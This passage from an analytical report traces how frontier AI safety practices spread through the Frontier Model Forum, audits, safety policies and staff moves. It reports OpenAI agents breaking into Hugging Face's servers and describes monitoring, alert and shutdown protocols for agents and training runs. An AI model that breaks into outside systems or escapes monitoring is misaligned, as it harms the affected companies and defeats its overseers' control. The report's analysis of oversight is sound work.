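
Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on the safety of the most capable AI models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and the forum's *Membership* listed the same six companies in mid-2025. Through the forum, the mainstream tech firms Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can learn from Anthropic and OpenAI without hiring anyone from either.

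To join the forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, and show that it has safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluations and help fund the forum for at least three years. These rules could spread a practice by themselves if a company created a safety review in order to join. But a company that wants to join probably has one already, and the published criteria don't provide for inspections or for penalties if a member later ignores its review.

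In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers: weaknesses in models and their safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. One such weakness is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request so that a model does something its developer trained it to refuse. If researchers at Anthropic discover a jailbreak that may work on other companies' models, the forum can put them in touch with the right people at Google or Meta. A recruit from Anthropic might eventually bring the same knowledge, but by then attackers could have been using the jailbreak for months.

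Sharing remains voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The forum gave no numbers, and it has an interest in reporting success. It also planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies.

The forum has turned some of this material into common methods. The update describes guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack, such as questions about dangerous viruses, along with sets of questions for testing how models respond. The forum also publishes issue briefs and technical reports. In a brief from May, Frontier Model Forum (2026) explains why companies shouldn't confuse sharing information with reporting incidents or responding to them, since each needs its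 own rules. These documents can help companies outside the forum, but members don't have to follow them.

Companies share information most readily when doing so also protects their business. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI used the forum to exchange information about competitors that trained cheaper models on the outputs of the three companies' models. A company loses very little by warning the others about such copying. It would be much more embarrassing to tell them that it nearly released a dangerous model, although that would be more useful for safety.

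The table compares the forum with the two older bodies.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | The members themselves | Visiting teams, including staff from other companies | The forum, using evidence supplied at entry |
| Pressure on weak members | Private persuasion | Grades known to other chief executives, higher premiums | No published penalties |
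| Regulator's part | None in the programme | Can inspect or close a plant | None in the forum |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited | Strong |

The forum is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO in its lack of outside checks. It could still succeed, because six companies can watch each other more easily than 160 can, and its main work is exchanging warnings, which helps every member. The lesson from Responsible Care applies mainly to costly practices, such as delaying a release to test a model, because a member can skip them and still benefit from the forum's reputation.

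### The planned standards authority

Three of the forum's members want a body with a larger role. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

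*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposed body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies based the plan on FINRA, the organisation that oversees American brokers, but had not said how the new body would enforce its standards. FINRA can expel a dishonest brokerage because American law requires brokerages to join an organisation of this kind and has a government agency oversee it. A voluntary body would have no such power over a company that chose to leave.

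The companies had first wanted government involvement. Li Jia, writing in Chinese for Wallstreetcn, relays The Information's account that the White House had drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The working group did not expect to cover Meta in its first round of assessments. If that holds, the new body would mostly set rules for companies that already want them and leave out a large developer that may need the pressure more. Some people in the industry also worried that the body could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for some competitors, especially open-source developers, to help set the standards.

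### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition, such as agreements to fix prices or limit what they sell. This makes it risky for an industry body to punish its members, which King and Lenox give as one reason the chemical association was so lenient. The same law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to release new models more slowly, even for safety reasons.

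In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making an illegal agreement (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies meanwhile asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

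The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing antitrust law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts whose anonymous answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also saw no need for an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance. One form of guidance is the Justice Department's business review letter, which companies can request to learn whether the department intends to challenge a plan they describe. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

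Another expert cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The society had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Courts could reject the same argument from AI companies that agreed to delay their models.

Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to sharing most safety practices than the dispute suggests. A company that warns a competitor about a jailbreak, or explains how it tests for hacking ability, isn't restricting what either of them sells. The Frontier Model Forum says its sharing arrangements comply with antitrust law. The legal risk is greater when members agree on a penalty or a joint delay, the measures that would do most to stop free riding.

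### What an outside evaluator can change

An outside evaluator can check a company without needing its competitors to agree on anything. The best-known example is METR, the nonprofit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and contributed to the first frontier safety policies. In 2026 it tested the systems OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. OpenAI later reported that it was monitoring its training runs more widely.

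This may be a case of a safety practice changing without a hire. A link is plausible because the timing fits and METR's test concerned the same kind of monitoring that OpenAI expanded. But there is no similar untested company to compare OpenAI with. The Hugging Face break-in had also given OpenAI a strong reason to improve its monitoring that year, and its own staff had reportedly raised the subject before then. The test may have started the change, sped it up or only confirmed a decision OpenAI had already made.

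An outside evaluator has some advantages over a new recruit. Its staff don't depend on the company they are testing for promotion, and they return to colleagues who share their standards, so they are less likely to adopt the company's habits. An evaluator that works with several companies can also learn which methods work best and recommend them to the next one. Confidentiality agreements limit how much detail it can pass on, but it can still use what it has learned to design its next test.

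But an evaluator sees only what the company agrees to show it, and it leaves when the test is over. Someone inside the company then has to make the changes it recommends and maintain them. If no one there understands the evaluator's advice, the company may still need to hire someone who does.

### The proposal for independent audits

Outside testing of AI companies mostly depends on private arrangements that let the company influence when tests happen and what the public hears about them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing these arrangements with regular audits. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, wrote it with researchers from many organisations, including METR.

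One proposal defines an audit as rigorous third-party checking of a company's systems, practices, and claims about safety and security, based on secure access to non-public information. The auditors would look at the whole company rather than one model. They might read records of how executives decided on a release, interview staff, and examine models the company uses internally but doesn't sell. Their findings would expire when something important changed, such as the arrival of a new model.

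Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice in AI and would be the starting point for all frontier companies. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- Level 2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company.
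- Levels 3 and 4 would require auditors to take still less for granted. At level 4 they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Audits could spread safety practices directly, because auditors would compare each company with the best practice in the industry as well as with its own promises. If one company found a better way to test its models, auditors could start expecting the others to use it. But a company could prepare for an audit by doing only what is on the auditors' list, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the risk of such box-ticking.

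A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms for audits, other ways of paying for them, and a separate body to oversee the auditors. Some supporters of this proposal have a stake in it, since their organisations could get more work if audits became routine. Who should choose the auditors was already an open question in September 2026, when IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) reported that both companies were calling for outside checks while developing private systems of oversight.

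The proposal by Brundage and colleagues has no penalty of its own for a company that refuses an audit or does badly in one. They suggest that governments require audits when buying AI systems for sensitive uses such as defence, and settle how far ordinary insurance covers harm from AI. If insurers then charged more to companies that did badly in audits, they would put the same kind of pressure on AI developers as they do on nuclear plants.

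Unlike INPO, the system Brundage and colleagues propose would make people wait before moving from an AI company to an auditor or the other way round, so that no one goes easy on a former or future employer. INPO accepts that risk and uses its members' own engineers as reviewers, because they know how a plant works and take what they learn back to their jobs. A waiting period would make an AI auditor more independent, but its staff might know less about the newest models and would have to wait before taking what they had learned to an AI company.

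## How frontier safety policies spread among AI companies

Many of the promises an AI company can be audited against are in its frontier safety policy. One company had such a policy in September 2023, and twelve had one by March 2025. Staff moves explain little of this timing, since at least six of the twelve published their policies in February 2025, the deadline they had promised governments.

### How a policy works

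A frontier safety policy consists mainly of if-then rules. The company names a capability that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold above which its ordinary precautions are no longer enough. It then tests its models. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards before going further, such as better protection against theft of the model's weights or filters that block dangerous requests.

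OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turning them into working attacks without human help.

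OpenAI applied this rule to its Astra model in August 2026. New test results and expert advice led the company to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also slowed the model's development until the safeguards were ready, as the framework required. After more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September).

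This is OpenAI's own account, but it describes implementation as well as adoption. The safeguards required extra computing power, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much as running the monitored models.

The rules still leave a lot to judgement. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's top management can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

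### From one policy to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September that year. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework 90 days later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

A few days later, at a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish a policy of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. The table lists the dates alongside the outside events that might explain them.

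| Date | What companies published | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy | METR's proposal, the same year |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's policy | UK AI Safety Summit, the month before |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's policy | Seoul summit, the same month |
| Mid-2024 | Policies from Magic and Naver | None |
| February 2025 | Policies from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft, and a draft from xAI | Seoul deadline, the same month |
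| By March 2025 | Nvidia's policy | Seoul deadline |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's separate document for regulators | California's SB 53, in force from January |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's separate document for regulators | SB 53 and the EU code of practice |

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral in France and Zhipu AI in China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The total was still 12 in March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Much of the activity since then has been revision of existing policies. Anthropic alone issued four more versions of its policy between April and July.

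A company can also follow the practice without publishing a policy, as Zhipu (now called Z.ai) did when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights.

### What explains the timing

Nine companies published their first policy between June 2024 and March 2025. At least six did so in February 2025, including the mainstream tech firms Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. An even spread would have been about one a month, so the deadline clearly affected when companies published.

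It is harder to tell whether the commitments also affected how many companies published policies. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed, and neither had published a policy when researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI reviewed the field for a study of the twelve policies. But companies tend to sign promises they already expect to keep, so this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of signing. Eight signatories missed the deadline for publishing a policy on severe risks and appear to have faced no penalty beyond some embarrassment.

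If hiring had driven the spread, companies would have published their policies at different times, each some months after a knowledgeable person arrived. Two of the mainstream firms had made relevant hires before publishing their policies. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in March 2024, and Amazon hired founders of the start-up Adept, including a former OpenAI vice president, that June. But a common cause explains the timing better, because both companies published in the same month as firms without such recruits, and Amazon had made its promise in Seoul before the Adept team arrived. As far as anyone outside can tell, neither company hired these people to write safety rules.

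OpenAI's case is odder because the people had moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI more than two years before Anthropic published its policy. OpenAI may have watched what its former colleagues were doing, much as chip firms came to cite the patents of companies that had hired their engineers. But it could also work from METR's public proposal, which OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* credits. The UK summit in November 2023 gave OpenAI another reason to act, and it wrote an update for the summit announcing a forthcoming framework and a new team to run it. The team's first leader, Aleksander Madry, came from a university.

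Companies could also get help without hiring anyone. SaferAI contributed to G42's policy. METR advises frontier AI companies and has released *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template with sample wording that anyone may copy. A company still needs people who can run the tests, and the publication dates don't show who those people were or where they learned to do it.

### What the law added

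The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 that September. All twelve companies had published their first policies by then, so neither text can have prompted them directly. Some companies may have been preparing for rules they expected, since the EU had passed the underlying AI Act in 2024.

The law does explain the later documents. A company that signs the EU code must define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a policy. A company that breaks its policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

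OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, the same figures as California's law. Its highest level for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold from the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. So the voluntary policies helped shape the law, as Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the first policy. The companies then reused their own wording to comply.

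The law also led OpenAI to restore a subject it had dropped. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The EU code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess, and the subject reappears in OpenAI's 2026 document. The new section is thin, and in it OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that watching for abuse after release works better than testing a model beforehand. A regulator can get a company to add a topic to its policy fairly quickly, but can't provide a good test for the risk if none exists.

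Fining companies for breaking their own promises may also give them a reason to promise less, or to put their more ambitious promises in a document that the law doesn't cover. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep a voluntary policy alongside the one they wrote for regulators. OpenAI says it has two because its practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires, which is a reasonable explanation.

### What later companies copied

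METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition) tracks nine elements across the twelve policies. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a plan for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine state conditions for halting a release. Only eight state conditions for halting development, which is a more demanding commitment. The least common element, found in seven policies, is a commitment to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities, since an easy test can miss dangerous ones.

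METR records whether a policy includes an element, but not how firm the commitment is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI study, grades the wording too. It scores each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for a partial treatment, and 75% for a detailed one with minor gaps. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". The criteria have different weights within four equally weighted areas (risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance). After the initial scoring, at least two other researchers checked the scores for consistency.

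The table puts the two assessments side by side. The number of elements is a count from METR's lists.

| Company | Elements METR found (of 9) | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
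| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The three mainstream tech firms, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, copied the structure and nearly every element of the earlier policies but scored about 20%. They often left out details that an outsider would need to check whether the company had kept its word. All three list ways of preventing misuse, for example, without specifying which apply at which level of capability. The three earliest policies average 29% and the nine later ones about 16%. Part of that gap may come from practice, since the early companies had revised their policies several times by 2025.

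Scores are low across the board partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of experience. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company adopting the best existing wording on each criterion from any of the twelve would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. On governance alone, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, a criterion on which nine of the other companies score zero. Anthropic has an executive who oversees compliance with its policy, and eight companies score zero on that criterion.

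These policies are all public, so a company that wants a better one can read its competitors'. Most companies had not adopted the best provisions in their competitors' policies, and hiring a researcher who knew about them would not have changed that unless management also wanted to be bound by them. Companies may also not follow some of the best provisions they have written. Sixteen of the 65 top scores belong to companies outside the five with the most capable models, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to do what their policies say.

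On some points there was nothing to copy. All twelve score zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Some companies kept the structure of these policies but changed which risks they cover. Eleven of the policies cover biological or chemical weapons. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discrimination. The company declined to cover nuclear risks or models that copy themselves, saying that research on whether these would cause real harm was still immature.

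The scores rate only the companies' policy documents, and other measures rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers what companies do and publish, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also rated Google DeepMind higher. G42's third place calls for some caution too, because SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped write G42's policy, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

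xAI is a clear example of a gap between policy and practice. It had committed to sharing its test results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. The model's hacking ability exceeded thresholds that xAI had proposed in its February draft. The final version, in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

### How the promises loosened

xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened parts of their policies in 2025. xAI's draft had committed it to outside testing of its safeguards, and the final version only mentioned documents that xAI "may" give to testers. The draft had xAI notifying the police immediately in some emergencies, which also became something it "may" do. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. In its third version, that September, it removed the number and the dates. It also replaced the names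 of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company explained these changes, according to Stelling and colleagues, who note that a company might simplify its public text and still tighten its internal rules.

Both revisions appeared within about three months of the EU code, so approaching regulation didn't stop companies from making their voluntary promises vaguer, and may have encouraged them to.

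Companies have also adopted clauses that let them relax their safeguards if rivals relax theirs. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports. The company promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The September version of Google DeepMind's policy lets the company consider how much risk its model would add to what competitors' models already pose.

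Anthropic added its clause first, then OpenAI, then Google DeepMind, the same order in which they published their original policies. This order is consistent with imitation, and all the texts were public. But the three companies also had the same competitors and worried about falling behind, so each could have reached the idea independently.

Critics fear that such clauses could lead companies to weaken their safeguards one after another. If one company does so, a second can argue that its own model now adds little to the danger, and a third can point to both. Every company could end up with weaker protection without having broken a promise. The Frontier Model Forum has argued, however, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both arguments seem right, so no company can solve the problem alone. This is again a free-rider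 problem, and the clauses give each company a written right to weaken its safeguards.

### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped language describing it as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That language had implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards couldn't keep up.

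Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards, including the filters it introduced in May 2025 to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The policy now recommends stronger measures for all companies, such as security that can stop a hostile government from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic will adopt these measures if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

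Anthropic also added a Risk Report and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Every three to six months, the Risk Report will assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally. The roadmap lists nonbinding goals that the company will publicly grade itself on.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests were less decisive than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't easily argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory studies are slower, and more powerful models arrive before they end. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and some of the highest safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the strictest level of security is "currently not possible".

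Anthropic also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or a pause. Williams and Freund find this argument and the problem of competition largely convincing. They think Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly, and they prefer the last.

They still see a loss. A company that has promised to pause attracts scrutiny when it doesn't, and the public would take an actual pause as a sign that the danger is serious. A Risk Report in which a company says the risk is too high but justifies a release anyway won't have the same effect. Some people who had taken the promise as binding have also lost trust in Anthropic's other commitments. The new reports rely mostly on Anthropic's own judgement, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances. Williams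 and Freund add that a company which blames a lack of collective action ought to push harder for regulation.

One concern about diffusion is that many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's. If Anthropic, which invented the promise, calls it unrealistic, others may drop theirs and skip the extra reporting. However, the new version also commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works better than its own and the cost is similar. Few companies have written such a commitment into their own rules, and Anthropic could do much of this copying without hiring anyone from the competitor.

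In this case a newcomer did shape a company's policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version, had joined Anthropic only the year before. He came from philanthropy and had long worried about the risks of AI, yet the third version promises less in some respects than the policy in place when he joined. Hiring a safety-minded person won't always make a company's rules stricter.

### OpenAI's rewriting of its rules

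OpenAI began to rewrite its own rules six months later, prompted by its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July and the test results from Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, argues that the company needs an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

The break-in exposed a weakness in rules that depend on thresholds. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level. The framework's strictest requirements for models in development therefore did not apply to the agents that escaped. OpenAI had been monitoring the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools.

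OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It extended monitoring to all such training, and to all tests involving tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

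So far, OpenAI's published changes have tightened its policy, so Williams and Freund's fear that others would follow Anthropic's example has not come true there. A serious accident and a frightening test result appear to have influenced OpenAI more than Anthropic's revision did. Still, a company that rewrites its rules just after a model has crossed a threshold could also move the threshold, and Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders find it hardest to judge changes made close to an important release. A list of every change and the reason for it would help outsiders judge them.

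OpenAI had not finished the new framework by late September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out some early guidelines. The company now believes developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before they continue it. It says it is still working towards a full safety case of the kind used in aviation. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards for all AI developers.

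## Safety staff who moved between AI companies

OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic six months before it began rewriting its safety rules. In between, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, so either the hire or the break-in could have prompted the changes. Other moves by safety staff are just as hard to interpret, and none of the four best-documented cases passes all four tests of whether a hire caused a change.

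### How many people move, and where

The largest count comes from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's figures. Of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one it lost. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for each one it lost, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic hired 22.

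Anthropic was already gaining engineers from its rivals a year earlier. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes the investment firm SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Both companies had more engineers to lose than Anthropic did, which may explain part of the gap.

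Automated counts of named moves are much less reliable. Keenable, a service that compiles reports from web searches, produced three counts for almost the same period, from January 2025 to August 2026. *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* lists 50 moves, *Meta drew the largest share of reported frontier-lab researcher moves since 2025* lists 19, and *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* lists 21. In all three, the most common move was from OpenAI to Meta, which made up between a quarter and a third of the total. The counts may agree on this only because of which moves journalists like to write about.

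None of these counts separates safety staff from other employees. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, so it may miss the heads of safety teams. People who know the field can name about twenty Anthropic employees, including some of its founders, who spent years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But that list is from memory and leaves out people who moved the other way, such as Tomek Korbak, who worked at Anthropic before OpenAI.

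The moves that attract the most attention usually involve people who build models. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's work on Gemini, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes neither as a safety researcher. People often move more for money than for principle. When staff left the start-up Thinking Machines in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise".

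DeepMind lost staff while it was tightening limits on what its researchers could publish. According to Nolan, the company introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers and made it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in its products. A researcher who leaves may therefore know things about those weaknesses that competitors can't learn from published work, though confidentiality terms still apply.

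### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several other researchers, and they founded Anthropic the following year. According to Fortune (2025), they left partly because they worried that OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic* links the split to OpenAI's more commercial focus after Microsoft became involved in 2019.

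Anthropic's founders brought at least one method to the company. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, were among the researchers who described reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, and Anthropic used it to train its early assistants. Its use there can be traced to particular people, but the method was public, and rivals such as Meta used it too.

Anthropic's safety practices can't be compared before and after its founders arrived, because the company didn't exist before then. They could instead be compared with those of other young companies that build large models. Mistral had published no frontier safety policy by December 2025, and xAI's scored less than half as high as Anthropic's in the study by Stelling and colleagues. These companies also differ from Anthropic in many other ways, including their investors and customers. Still, Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had also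 helped found OpenAI, so its founders' past at OpenAI can't by itself explain why Anthropic took more care over its policy.

The beliefs of Anthropic's founders probably explain both why they left OpenAI and how they ran their own company. They very likely did make a difference at Anthropic, but they might have run it the same way if they had never worked at OpenAI. The same problem arose with the founders of Silicon Valley law firms. A safety researcher who joins Microsoft or Amazon also lacks the control that Anthropic's founders had over the budget and release dates.

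### Jan Leike and Andrea Vallone

Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, the same month he resigned from OpenAI. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* lists the three subjects he planned to work on:

- Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise models that may know more than they do.
- Weak-to-strong generalization concerns whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour from a weaker supervisor.
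- Automated alignment research uses AI to do some of the safety research itself.

Leike's team at OpenAI had published work on weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023, so his work at the two companies is clearly linked. However, his subjects at Anthropic are research subjects and not yet safety practices that staff repeat on every model. Anthropic's researchers had also published on scalable oversight in 2022, before he arrived, and the company presumably hired him because it wanted more of that work.

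Leike's old team was disbanded, so his move seems to have shifted some research from one company to another more than it spread a practice to both. His move may also have drawn other people to Anthropic, as star scientists drew others to university departments. Andrea Vallone left OpenAI in January 2026 and joined Anthropic's alignment team under Leike.

Vallone had spent three years at OpenAI and founded its Model Policy research team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year there she led research on how a model should respond when users become emotionally dependent on it or show signs of a mental health problem. She said hardly anyone had worked on this before. This kind of knowledge is probably partly tacit, because a researcher has to judge when concern for a user becomes intrusive or when a reassuring answer makes things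 worse.

No public account links Vallone to a particular change at Anthropic. If Anthropic's models did start to treat distressed users differently in 2026, outside pressure would be an obvious explanation. Some users, including teenagers, had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and the lawsuits and Senate hearings that followed gave every company a reason to improve.

Vallone's case would be easier to study than the others, though, because outsiders can observe how a model answers. They could send the same messages to models that Anthropic and several other companies released before and after January 2026, and compare how the answers changed. The other companies faced the same public pressure but didn't hire her. A larger improvement at Anthropic would be decent evidence that she had an effect, especially if the new answers followed an approach she had developed at OpenAI. Researchers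 would have to do this before the companies withdraw the older models.

### Dylan Scandinaro and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, after most of a year without one. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said strong safety measures were essential because OpenAI was working on "extremely powerful models".

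By November, OpenAI had changed how it handled its newest models a good deal. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on the 18th, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists network isolation during training and shutdown within 35 seconds among the measures. A safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

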